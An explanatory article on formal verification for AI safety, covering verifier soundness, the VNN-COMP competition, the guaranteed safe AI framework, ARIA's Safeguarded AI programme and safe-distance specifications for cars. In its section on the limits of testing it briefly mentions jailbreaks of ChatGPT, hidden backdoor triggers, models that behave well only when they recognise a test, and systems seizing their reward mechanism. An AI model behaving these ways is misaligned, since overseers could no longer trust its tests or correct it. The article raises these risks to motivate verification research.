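# Formal specification and system-level verification for AI safety

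## Background: what it means to prove a learned system safe

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system behaves only in ways its specification allows. The specification is a mathematical statement of which behaviours are acceptable. Engineers apply formal verification to processor circuits, flight software and cryptographic code, and AI safety researchers are trying to apply it to systems that contain machine learning. One research agenda is to prove facts about a whole system in its surroundings. Another is to build better tools for proving facts about trained neural networks, and both use the same few concepts.

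Most of these specifications are safety properties, which require that some bad event never happens, or happens with at most a stated probability. For example, "the car never hits the one in front" is a safety property, but "the car eventually arrives" is not. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper for the whole-system agenda, uses "safety" more loosely to mean the most important requirements of any logical form, but the narrow sense is enough for collisions.

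### Testing some inputs, proving something about all of them

Testing is not enough where errors are intolerable, because each test checks a system on only one input, and the system in use may receive any input from a large set. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) give this usual reason in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*.

A one-line C function is enough to see the problem. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, discuss SoftSign, which divides a number x by |x| + 1 and so squeezes every number into the range between −1 and 1. The specification is that SoftSign never decreases: if x₂ is at least x₁, then SoftSign(x₂) is at least SoftSign(x₁). A programmer who tries 1, 2, 10 and 1,000 gets 0.5, 0.667, 0.909 and 0.999, and may well stop there. Trying every pair of 32-bit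 numbers at a billion pairs a second would take nearly three centuries. (There is a shortcut. It suffices to compare each number with the next one up, about four billion checks, but the shortcut is itself a small proof about all pairs.)

The proof on paper takes one line. For positive x, x/(x + 1) equals 1 − 1/(x + 1), which grows with x because 1/(x + 1) shrinks, and the negative side follows by symmetry. This covers every real number, but the C program still violates the specification. In a counterexample from Manino and colleagues, SoftSign(15) comes out as 0.9375 but SoftSign(15.00000286…) comes out as 0.93749994. Adding 1 to the larger input gives a number just past 16, where 32-bit floating-point numbers are twice as far apart as they are just below 16. The sum is therefore rounded up, which makes the quotient too small.

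The proof is correct, but it applies to SoftSign over the real numbers, and the computer runs C code that rounds its results. A verification claim therefore needs three parts: *under assumptions A about the surroundings, system S satisfies specification P*. Here P is "never decreases", A includes how the processor rounds, and S is either the mathematical function, for which the claim is true, or the C code, for which it is false.

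For a neural network f on its own, Vorobyov and Ilyushin write the claim as "for all x in X, ψ(f(x))", meaning that the output has the property ψ for every admissible input x. The only assumption is the choice of the set X. A proof about a system that acts on the world also requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and of how its actions affect them. Dalrymple and colleagues stress that any guarantee holds relative to that model. If the model is wrong, the system may be dangerous even if the proof contains no errors.

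Testing can support a statistical claim. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in, and infer that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is slightly generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of completing a million without one. At the conventional 95% confidence level, the test supports only a rate below three per million. The inference also rests on its own assumption A, that the test miles represent the conditions the car will later face. The same paper notes that other drivers could become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would make this assumption false. A proof removes the sampling error but still depends on its assumptions.

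### What a verifier can answer

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a system meets a specification or to find a case where the system doesn't. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) lists its possible answers as true, false and unknown. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or disproves the property.

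Vorobyov and Ilyushin use a small calculation to show how a verifier can be sound without being complete. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Adding their sum to their difference always gives 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. A verifier that tracks only the range of each intermediate number calculates that the sum and the difference each lie between −2 and 2. Because it does not track that both depend on the same inputs, it gives the final answer a range of −4 to 4, which is correct but too wide. The verifier can therefore prove the specification "never above 5", but it returns "unknown" for "never above 3", even though that is also true. A complete verifier would continue, typically by splitting the inputs into smaller ranges and computing again.

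The opposite failing, unsoundness, is more dangerous. Szász and colleagues define a verifier as complete if it never misses a true property. They note that a search for bad inputs meets this definition if it answers "true" whenever it finds none. Such a search is unsound because it can overlook a bad input and answer "true" when the property is false. One such program, SobolBox, entered the 2025 round of VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural-network verifiers. It samples inputs, and its developer describes its "proved" verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers counted 55 of SobolBox's results as incorrect under a strict check, and 437 once they accepted counterexamples that failed the check by no more than a millionth.

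The two definite answers also differ in how far an outsider has to trust them. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a bare "proved" comes with nothing to run. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules that reflect this difference. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that the organisers can run. A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. Even so, eight of the thirteen tools in 2026 had at least one result marked as incorrect. The winner had one and an unfinished newcomer had 955. These counts include violations reported without a valid counterexample, so they overstate the number of false proofs. Still, a verifier can have bugs even if its algorithm is sound on paper.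 The competition therefore includes problems with planted counterexamples that ordinary search methods rarely find, so that a tool that claims to prove one of them is known to be faulty.

### A neural network as a function

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a list of numbers. It consists of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the products, adds a constant, and in most layers passes each result through a simple non-linear function. The most common is ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without ReLU or a similar function, all the layers together would reduce to a single linear formula.

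A network small enough to write by hand might set a car's acceleration from the gap g, in metres, to the car ahead. Its first layer computes h₁ = max(0, 40 − g) and h₂ = max(0, g − 40), and its second computes the acceleration a = 0.05 h₂ − 0.3 h₁, in metres per second squared. At a gap of 60 metres the car speeds up at 1 m/s², and at 30 metres it brakes at 3 m/s². This network is simple enough to prove things about in one's head. For every gap between 20 and 30 metres, h₂ is zero and h₁ is at least 10, so a is at most −3, which means the car brakes at 3 m/s² or harder.

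People can also understand how this network works, because the 40 is the gap the designer wants and the 0.3 sets how hard to brake. For real networks, engineers instead collect examples of inputs with the desired outputs, and a training program adjusts the weights little by little until the network's answers fit the examples. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) write in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that people usually view a trained network as a program that emerges from data, without anyone having directed how it computes. A trained controller that behaved just like the one above might spread that behaviour over thousands of weights, none of which stands for the desired gap.

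This is why ordinary program verification helps so little. A verifier for ordinary code relies on structure the programmer wrote, such as functions with a purpose, loops with an exit condition, and checks that an index stays within its array. It proves a small fact about each part and combines these facts. A neural network's code is the same few operations whether the network processes road signs or X-rays, and the purpose of each weight isn't written anywhere in it. The number of cases is also a problem. Each ReLU unit either passes its input on or returns zero, so the 300 units in a small network for aircraft collision avoidance, one of the benchmarks used by Kaulen and colleagues, allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or roughly 10⁹⁰.

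Manino and colleagues tested eight leading software verifiers on 912 small C programs, ranging from single activation functions such as SoftSign to complete networks with up to 170,000 weights. Each program came with a property already known to be true or false. On average the verifiers gave the correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. The task is hard because it includes every rounding error, and the tools were mostly designed for other kinds of code. Special-purpose verifiers for networks do far better, largely because they analyse the idealised function and ignore rounding. As with SoftSign, their proofs can therefore fail for the program that actually runs. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour changes with the order or precision of the computer's arithmetic, and every verifier they tested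 gave wrong results on them.

Even with faster tools, people would still have to decide what to prove. Nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a car 30 metres away, and there would be little need for the network if one existed. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that there is also usually no precise definition of the inputs a network will meet in use. People who write specifications therefore mostly settle for small regions around examples from the training data. This is why local robustness is popular. It means that a network's answer stays the same for all inputs within a small distance of a given input, and it can be specified without defining the right answer.

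### One car following another

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) behind another car at the same speed. A camera takes a picture of the road, and a neural network, the perception network, estimates the gap from the picture. A second network, the learned controller, uses the estimate to set the acceleration. The car's motion changes the gap, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats ten times a second. This is called a closed loop, because the controller's actions affect its later inputs. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) models such systems with three functions, one each for the vehicle's physics, the controller and the perception, and defines safety as the overall system avoiding a set of unsafe states.

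For the car, the unsafe states are those with too small a gap. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) simulates almost the same scene, in which a car brakes abruptly in front of another, and counts any distance below 2 metres as a crash. In the claim for our car, S is the camera, both networks, the brakes and the car. P is the condition that the gap never falls below that same 2-metre threshold. A specifies how hard the car ahead can brake, how well the tyres grip, how large the gap is at the start, and what the camera's pictures look like at each distance and in each light. P concerns an outcome on the road rather than pixels or weights, so no one can state it about either network alone.

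Proving that a network is locally robust does not prove that the system using it is safe. A perception network that outputs "50 metres" for every image is locally robust around every input, and a verifier would confirm this immediately, but a car that relied on it would be dangerous.

A statement about accuracy is better. A VNN-COMP benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues comes close to one. One network generates an image of a vehicle from a chosen distance and four other numbers that vary the scene, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier must show that, for small ranges of those five numbers, the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. Such a proof is useful, but it covers only images that the first network can generate. Even if the estimate were within 1 metre of the truth for every image the camera could ever take, the car would still be unsafe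 if its controller kept a gap of 10 metres. When the car ahead brakes, ours might brake just as hard but 0.6 seconds later, because taking images, computation and hydraulics all take time. During that delay our car travels 12 metres without slowing, which is more than the 10-metre gap.

Cordeiro and colleagues describe the general argument as a chain of three proofs. Network verifiers provide the first, which shows that the network has some property. The second shows that this property implies something about the real quantities that the vectors of numbers represent (here, metres of road), and the third shows that the surrounding program is therefore correct.

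The implication fails in the other direction too, since a car can be safe even if its perception network is often wrong. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) describes a car that starts braking as soon as one distance estimate falls below a threshold and keeps braking until it stops. Suppose the car needs 25 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle and its threshold is 45 metres. If it covers the 20 metres in between in one second and gets ten estimates in that time, nine can be badly wrong as long as the other is not. Similarly, in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracking program remembers a stopped car ahead until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. It takes five more consecutive misses, fourteen in total, to cause a crash.

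Whether a perception error matters depends on when it occurs. *The missing link* (2021) draws this distinction between benign and hazardous misperceptions. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) points out that engineers usually train perception networks to reduce overall error, regardless of how each error affects the vehicle. In the paper's tests on a camera system that helps aircraft avoid one another, weighting errors by their effect on collision risk reduced that risk by up to 37% compared with a conventionally trained network.

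A car can be proved safe without proving anything about its networks. For example, a radar can measure the gap, and a few lines of ordinary code can override the learned controller and brake whenever the gap nears the minimum safe stopping distance. The proof then needs the physics of braking, the correctness of that code, and an assumption that the radar works. If both networks were replaced with random number generators, the car would drive badly, but the proof would still hold.

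## Choosing what to prove: the whole system or the trained network

Before anyone can prove our car safe, someone has to decide what the proof will cover. A proof about the gap to the car ahead has to cover the camera, both networks, the brakes and the car ahead. A proof about the perception network alone could show, for example, that the distance estimate never jumps when the picture barely changes. A proof could also cover only the few lines of emergency-braking code. The choice determines who has to write the specification, what they have to assume, and how useful a finished proof is.

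### Proving something about the whole system

A proof about the gap is worth having because the gap is what people in the car care about. Its specification is also easier to write, since "the gap never falls below 2 metres" is a single inequality. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that engineers can define safety for an autonomous vehicle even when they cannot define correctness for its object detector.

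The proof itself is much harder, and trained networks add to the difficulty in five ways.

A system's surroundings are difficult to describe. Engineers who verify ordinary controllers often let the environment do anything within fixed limits and check that the system still meets its specification. This is too pessimistic on a road, because an accident is always possible if other drivers may do whatever their cars physically allow, and the verifier will report little besides such accidents. Researchers therefore use probabilities where they have the data to estimate them and worst cases elsewhere. They also try computing the weakest assumptions under which the car is safe, then having the car check those assumptions as it drives.

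A requirement on ordinary software is either met or not, but machine-learning engineers mostly trade off scores, such as comfort against speed. Often the only statement of correct behaviour is a set of labelled examples. Some researchers are designing languages that rank hard rules above scores, and others write programs that infer a specification from data.

The networks and their inputs are large. A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels is 1.8 million numbers, and almost every combination of those numbers is meaningless noise. It makes more sense to search over a few quantities that describe the scene, such as distance, time of day and the colour of the car ahead. This requires a program that can turn each description into a picture.

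A proof about a large system also has to be split into parts, normally one for each component. But a perception network has no complete specification of its own, so engineers need what Dalrymple and colleagues call "compositional verification without compositional specifications". They suggest starting from the requirement on the whole car and having a program infer the requirements each component must meet.

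A network trained without verification in mind may be impossible to verify afterwards. Engineers can instead feed the verifier's counterexamples back into training, keep the learned part within limits computed beforehand, and add a simple verified backup for when the assumptions fail.

Dalrymple and colleagues extend this kind of work from vehicles and robots to AI in general. Their framework, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three parts: a world model, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a guarantee others can audit. The guarantee must be quantitative, but a proven upper limit on the probability of harm is enough. Where nobody can find a proof, they also accept an estimate that is certain to approach such a limit as computing time increases. The world model must cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification,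 and should preferably err toward pessimism.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades world models, specifications and verifiers on separate scales. World models run from level 0, where the assumptions are only implicit in the training data, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is necessary. Specifications run from level 0 to level 7, which would capture everything people might want in all contexts. Verifiers run from level 0 to level 10, and only the top three levels give strong guarantees. At level 8, the verifier can report how much of the space of possibilities it has yet to cover. At level 9, it gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure, and at level 10, the argument is also short enough for people to read.

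The parts of our car example are at different levels. The 2-metre rule is a level 3 specification, handwritten and limited in scope. A braking model that experts have audited is a level 3 world model. But if a trained image generator stands in for the camera, that part of the world model is only at level 1, a black-box simulator. The framework allows such mixtures, and a level 9 verifier could still prove the 2-metre rule, but the proof would be about a car whose camera input comes from the image generator.

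Instead of modelling the world, one could try to turn the trained network into something people can read and prove things about that. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this may sometimes be easier. They expect modelling the world to be easier, by analogy with chess, whose rules are much simpler than a program that plays it well. The analogy favours their position, because the rules of chess describe the game completely, while the highway code describes only part of what happens in traffic. They leave the question of which approach is easier to be settled empirically, and say the answer may differ between fields.

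### The case against relying on tests and training

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the framework is needed because testing is not enough, and they give several reasons. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone who tampers with a model can plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find for anyone who doesn't already know it. Tests also have to resemble the conditions of use, and a system that can recognise a test may behave well only during the test. This last concern was mostly theoretical in 2024, but by 2026 frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) could often recognise tests.

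To train a system, developers have to express what they want as a score, and the score always leaves something out. Even if the score were perfect, the system could learn to seize control of the mechanism that assigns it instead of doing the task. Either problem can exist even when a system performs well in training.

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a British research programme, puts the difference in symbols. An evaluation takes a finite list of questions, samples a model's answers, and estimates how often they are unsafe. He would prefer a statement of the form

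for every C in I, P(harm | C) ≤ p,

where I is an infinite family of situations in which the system might start and p is a probability that society has agreed to accept. The important words are "for every", which no list of test questions can establish.

A middle way is to combine measurements with reasoning. Suppose tests show that the car's radar and camera each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both will miss the same obstacle only once in a million. But heavy rain could easily make them fail together more often, so the result depends on the independence assumption, which the tests did not examine.

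Dalrymple and colleagues also appeal to the history of engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade. Better materials and inspections presumably helped too. Bridge engineers relied on calculations and generous safety margins, and hardly ever on formal proofs, so the example supports using an explicit model, which is a weaker conclusion than the framework needs.

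The argument about training scores also applies to proofs, because proving that a system satisfies a specification doesn't add anything the specification left out. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that nearly every approach to AI safety needs some formal statement of what is wanted, so the problem is not unique to theirs. That is fair, but it means their case against testing is stronger than their case for proof. They themselves recommend continuing tests that need few resources alongside the more ambitious work.

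They also argue that specifications and verifiers, once they exist, can serve many models, whereas a test suite costs money every time a developer builds a new one. They add that rivals who don't trust each other could check the same proof, much as inspections have helped countries agree to nuclear treaties.

### Proving something about the trained network

Researchers on the network-level agenda start from a much smaller question: does every input in a set X give an output with the property ψ? For our perception network, X might contain every picture made by changing the brightness of each pixel in one photograph by at most 1%, and ψ might be that the estimate stays between 29 and 31 metres. Answering this question does not require a model of the road, the brakes or the other driver.

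This makes the problem easy to share. One group can publish a network in ONNX, a common file format for neural networks, and a VNN-LIB file that states the limits on the network's numbered inputs and outputs. Any other group can then run its verifier on the pair without knowing what the network is for. The yearly competition VNN-COMP works this way, and lets researchers see whether their tools are improving. System-level work has nothing quite like it, because each group tends to have its own vehicle, model of the surroundings and definition of safety.

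Researchers hope to make verifiers fast enough for networks in practical use. Vorobyov and Ilyushin, for instance, spread the computation over several graphics processors. But speed solves only part of the problem. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, lists two weaknesses of formal verification: it scales badly, and it often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because nobody has a formula for them. The workshop's participants also noted that research on attacks usually considers small numerical changes to an image, while cameras in the real world encounter disturbances such as rain, fog and objects that someone has altered.

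This matters for our car in fog, which changes nearly every pixel by a large amount but does not change the gap. The set of pictures within 1% of a clear photograph contains no foggy ones, so a proof about that set does not cover fog, however fast the verifier or large the network. Someone could choose an X that includes foggy pictures, but they would have to describe mathematically what fog does to a picture. That requires modelling the surroundings, which the network-level question seemed to avoid.

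Dalrymple concludes that specifications about inputs and outputs can express robustness, "but not any physical kind of safety". This is right about a network on its own, but a network property can help prove physical safety as a step in a longer proof. For example, a calculation about stopping could use the fact that the small handwritten controller always brakes at 3 m/s² or harder at gaps between 20 and 30 metres.

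### Proving something about what the AI produces

AI systems increasingly write things that people then use, such as programs, chip designs, and plans for running a power grid. A third option is to prove properties of these outputs rather than of the AI that wrote them.

Suppose a language model writes the car's emergency-braking code. The code has to compare the gap with the car's stopping distance, which is v²/(2b) for speed v and braking b. At 20 m/s and 8 m/s², that is 25 metres. Now suppose the code works in centimetres and stores v² as a 16-bit number, which cannot exceed 65,535. The speed is 2,000 cm/s, and its square, 4,000,000, wraps around to 2,304. The program then calculates a stopping distance of 1.44 centimetres. The calculation would be correct at low speeds, so a few tests in a car park would not reveal the error. An ordinary program verifier checks for this kind of mistake,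 whether a person or a machine wrote the code.

The program's author can therefore be a model far too large to analyse, or one that nobody trusts. But a malicious author could still exploit whatever the specification does not cover. For example, a program that meets its braking specification might also send the car's location to a stranger.

Software, however, often comes with a good specification. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is an AI that translates old programs from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The new program must behave the same as the old one and be free of certain classes of security hole. The old program supplies most of the specification, and the world model only has to cover what inputs can arrive and what an attacker can do.

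In *Safeguarded AI*, the British programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann makes such products the main target, a change from the programme's original aim. Her reason is that AI agents now write more code in an hour than a team of people once wrote in months, and the ability to check it has not kept up.

### What happened to the gatekeeper

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page of June 2026. The programme started in 2024 as an attempt to carry out the system-level agenda end to end, so its history is some evidence of how practical that agenda is.

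In his original thesis, Dalrymple planned to build what he called a gatekeeper. AI models of roughly human ability would help experts write a world model and a specification, and people would review every change. A stronger, possibly superhuman model would learn to do a job, such as balancing an electricity grid, in a way that made it easy to verify. Another model would search for a proof that it met the specification. People would put the system to work only after a small, verified program had checked the proof.

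His sample specification concerns outcomes in the world. It requires the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing to be below 1 in 10,000. Applying this takes some care. If "doing nothing" means that our car holds its speed, it hits the car ahead whenever that car stops. A crash under the learned controller would then not count against it, because the same people would have been hurt anyway.

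Dalrymple divided the work into three strands, each meant to refute a common objection. The first, a language and software tools, was meant to show that safety in the real world can be specified. The second, on machine learning, was meant to show that a provably safe AI could compete with an ordinary one. The third, trials in industry, was meant to show that people would use such an AI.

This approach reflected a political hope that rival AI developers would choose to limit how they used superhuman AI. In a simplified game-theoretic model, Dalrymple found that they could have reason to use it only within such guarantees, provided the route took less than 15 years and yielded more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way.

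ARIA set aside £18 million for an organisation to carry out the machine-learning strand, but cancelled the funding in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would win. A dedicated team seemed much less valuable to him because he expected "many of these capabilities to come online soon by default". When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer suggested stopping immediately.

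ARIA next changed the industrial trials, letting the first round of projects finish but dropping the planned second round on physical systems. Its aim had been to show that companies could offer powerful AI through something much safer than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA explained that this aim had rested on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that events had falsified it.

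Ammann took over as programme director in 2026, and in her thesis she calls a timely international consensus on the gatekeeper "less likely". The £18 million went to the software tools, which ARIA intends to release as open source for use by large numbers of AI agents. Applications now begin with cybersecurity. HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, set a precedent with verified software that withstood sustained attacks by experts, including on a crewed helicopter. The effort of writing such proofs has usually scaled poorly with the size of the system, and Ammann is betting that AI will change this before the programme ends in late 2027.

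The first call for cybersecurity teams closed on 1 July 2026. In early December, ARIA still planned to name the winners "in the coming months", according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, so that work has no results yet. ARIA has also opened a rolling call for teams that will build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week sprints, while a separate partner tries to break what they build. Some of the older theoretical work continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists Alessandro Abate's group at Oxford, which works on certifying AI agents, and Mirco Giacobbe's at Birmingham, which works on certificates for systems that involve chance. In industry, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

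ARIA's explanations don't suggest that anyone found the gatekeeper technically impossible. The programme stopped before the crucial experiment, which was to train a controller for a large physical system, prove a limit on its probability of failure, and show that it outperformed what operators already use. The technical claim is therefore still untested at that scale. The political claim has fared worse, because the plan needed developers to wait and they did not. Ammann writes that, under the new direction, how much AI can help people produce proofs still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. She also lists as unresolved whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, a question that a gatekeeper was supposed to make less pressing.

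### When each choice is sensible

| | Whole system | Trained network | Code and designs that AI produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the proof | Networks, sensors, ordinary software and surroundings together | One network, as a mathematical function | A program, chip design or other product |
| Source of the specification | The harm people want to avoid, as a set of unsafe states | Usually small regions around training examples, sometimes physical rules | The product's intended function, often taken from an older version, plus security rules |
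| Assumptions | The world model is accurate or errs towards pessimism | Inputs in use fall inside the region covered, and the computer's arithmetic matches the verifier's | Hardware and attackers behave as modelled |
| Kind of guarantee | The bad event never happens, or has at most a stated probability, in the modelled world | Every input in the region gets an acceptable output | The product meets its specification for every permitted input |
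| Main obstacle | Modelling people, weather and sensors | The size of the network, and properties that have no formula | Incomplete specifications, and the labour of proof |
| Example from the car | The gap never falls below 2 metres | A 1% change in brightness moves the estimate by at most 1 metre | The code brakes whenever the measured gap is below the stopping distance |

A whole-system proof is worth attempting where the harm is physical and the science is settled. Dalrymple's criteria for early applications are a useful guide. Experts should already understand the process, small differences in starting conditions should not greatly change the outcome, and there should be an existing controller to compare with. Lack of trust should also be what prevents automation. Following a car along a motorway meets these conditions fairly well, but crossing a square full of cyclists does not, because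 so much depends on what the cyclists decide to do.

Verifying a network makes sense when its inputs and outputs are physical quantities, so that people can write a rule they would endorse, or when a larger proof needs a fact about the network. Both are true of our car's controller. Verification helps less with the perception network. A robustness proof would rule out certain attacks and glitches, but the engineers would still have to establish by other means that the network's estimates are right.

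If an AI writes software that people will run many times, and they can specify what it should do, it is usually best to verify the software itself. Examples include cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating system kernels. Recent progress in AI has also helped this approach most, since the models that write the code can help write the proof.

Some requirements fit none of the three. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so a specification of harm would need a very detailed world model. The requirement could instead be that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read its beliefs from its weights. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading AI companies and government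 safety institutes, drew up research priorities around a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They judged that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave.

They still kept formal verification on their list of priorities, and its possible uses included verifying the software around a model and the measures that contain it. A developer who cannot prove anything about a chatbot's advice may still be able to prove that the program running the chatbot refuses every request to open a network connection. Like the proof about the radar and the brakes, this proof would hold whatever the neural network had learned.

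## Writing the safety specification and checking that it says what was meant

To prove that our car is safe, we have to turn "it should be safe" into mathematics. This takes five steps: name the harm, choose the quantities it depends on, choose a formal language, write the formula, and check that the formula means what people intended. A mistake at any step is serious because the verifier checks the car only against the formula, so a proof can be correct and give no sign that the formula is wrong.

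### From a harm to a formula

The harm here is hitting the car in front. Defining it this way is a choice, since it leaves out being hit from behind, which may happen if we brake hard. Whether we hit the car in front depends on the gap between us and on both our speeds, so the specification should use these quantities.

A common language for such rules is linear temporal logic, which describes how true-or-false facts may change from one moment to the next. Let the fact *too_close* be true whenever the gap is under 2 metres. The symbol □ means "always" and ¬ means "not", so the rule for our car is

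□ ¬too_close.

The logic works in discrete steps, and the formula does not cover what happens between them. If the steps are a tenth of a second apart, a car closing at 20 m/s travels 2 metres from one step to the next.

Longer formulas can go wrong in less obvious ways. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, give the example of a robot that, whenever it is at street 5, must stay out of parking lot 2 until it reaches house 4. They write this as

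□ (street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4)),

where → means "implies" and U means "until". In this logic, U also requires that the awaited event does happen. A robot that stops at street 5 and never moves again keeps out of the parking lot, but it violates the formula because it never reaches house 4. The English sentence doesn't settle whether that robot has disobeyed. A different operator, "weak until", would let it off. The choice between them changes what the robot has to do, and a person who reads only the English would not know that there was a choice.

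Linear temporal logic also treats a gap of 1.9 metres and a gap of 10 centimetres alike, as both are too close. Signal temporal logic works with measured quantities and clock time instead. If g(t) is the gap in metres at time t, then

□[0,60] (g(t) ≥ 2)

means that the gap stays at or above 2 metres for the next 60 seconds. Every recorded trip then has a numerical margin, which for this formula is the smallest value of g(t) − 2 during the minute. If the gap never drops below 5.3 metres, the margin is 3.3. If it drops to 1.4 metres, the margin is −0.6, and the negative sign means that the trip broke the rule. For "always" one takes the smallest margin over time, for "eventually" the largest, for "and" the smaller of two margins, and for "or" the larger.

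The margin is useful because a search program can look for trips with smaller and smaller margins until it finds one below zero. A true-or-false result would not show whether the search was getting closer. But margins need care when a formula mixes units. The margin for "the gap is at least 2 metres and the speed is at most 25 metres per second" is the smaller of the gap margin and the speed margin, so measuring only the gap in feet instead of metres could change which one is smaller.

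Neither formula leaves room for chance. Where nobody can rule out a crash altogether, the specification can limit its probability, as in

P(the trip violates □[0,60] (g(t) ≥ 2)) ≤ p.

The period matters as much as p. A limit of 1 in 10,000 per trip is fairly strict, but the same limit per decision would allow a controller that makes ten decisions a second to fail about every 17 minutes.

Some specifications compare the system with what would have happened without it. Dalrymple's sample specification limits the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This differs from limiting the increase in total harm. Suppose 1 trip in 1,000 ends in a crash without the AI, and a different 1 in 1,000 ends in a crash with it. Total harm has not increased, but in 1 trip in 1,000 the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed, which is ten times Dalrymple's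 limit of 1 in 10,000. Checking his version requires a world model that can replay the same trip with and without the AI, while checking the increase only requires comparing two averages.

### A formula for the safe distance

"The gap never falls below 2 metres" describes the result people want, but not when the car has to start braking. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) specifies when, as part of a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. All three researchers worked at Mobileye, which makes driving systems.

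They begin with a worst case. The car in front suddenly brakes at B, the hardest braking that the rules assume. Our car takes a reaction time ρ to respond and, as bad luck would have it, accelerates at a during that time. It then brakes at b, the weakest braking the rules permit. If our speed is v_r and the front car's is v_f, the smallest safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½a·ρ² + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

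or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance our car covers while reacting. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last is the front car's braking distance, which counts in our favour because the front car moves forward too.

With both cars at 20 m/s, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the terms are 10, 0.25, 55.1 and 25 metres, so d is 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving. A reaction time of 1 second gives 56.5 metres. The extra half second adds about 16 metres, of which the car travels about 11 before it starts braking and 5 because it brakes from a higher speed.

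The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop. This is enough if the front car brakes harder than ours. Once both cars have the same speed, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both stand still. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. But if our car brakes much harder than the one in front, the gap can be smallest somewhere in between. For example, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s and a lorry in front that brakes at 2 m/s² from 10 m/s both need 25 metres to stop. With zero reaction time, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, but at that distance our car would hit the lorry immediately. The condition that b is smaller than B appears in the proof by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues but not in the statement it proves, so a programmer who copied only the formula would miss it.

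They then add a rule for what the car must do when the gap becomes unsafe. It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the reaction time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still unsafe, it must not set off. They show by induction that a car that follows this rule never hits the one in front, since each unsafe period starts from a safe gap and ends without a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result for driving along a lane with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

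The formula only prevents contact, so our 2-metre rule needs 42.4 metres instead of 40.4. It also leaves out a good deal:

- It takes the true speeds and the true gap. If the camera puts the front car's speed at 22 m/s instead of 20, the formula returns 35.1 metres, which is 5 metres too short.
- The front car may brake harder than B. At 9 m/s² instead of 8, our car could hit it at up to 4.7 m/s. Whether B = 8 is true of real cars is a question about the world model.
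- It covers one lane and cars that never reverse, so it doesn't apply when the car ahead rolls back down a hill. Later parts of the same paper extend the rules to sideways movement, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views.

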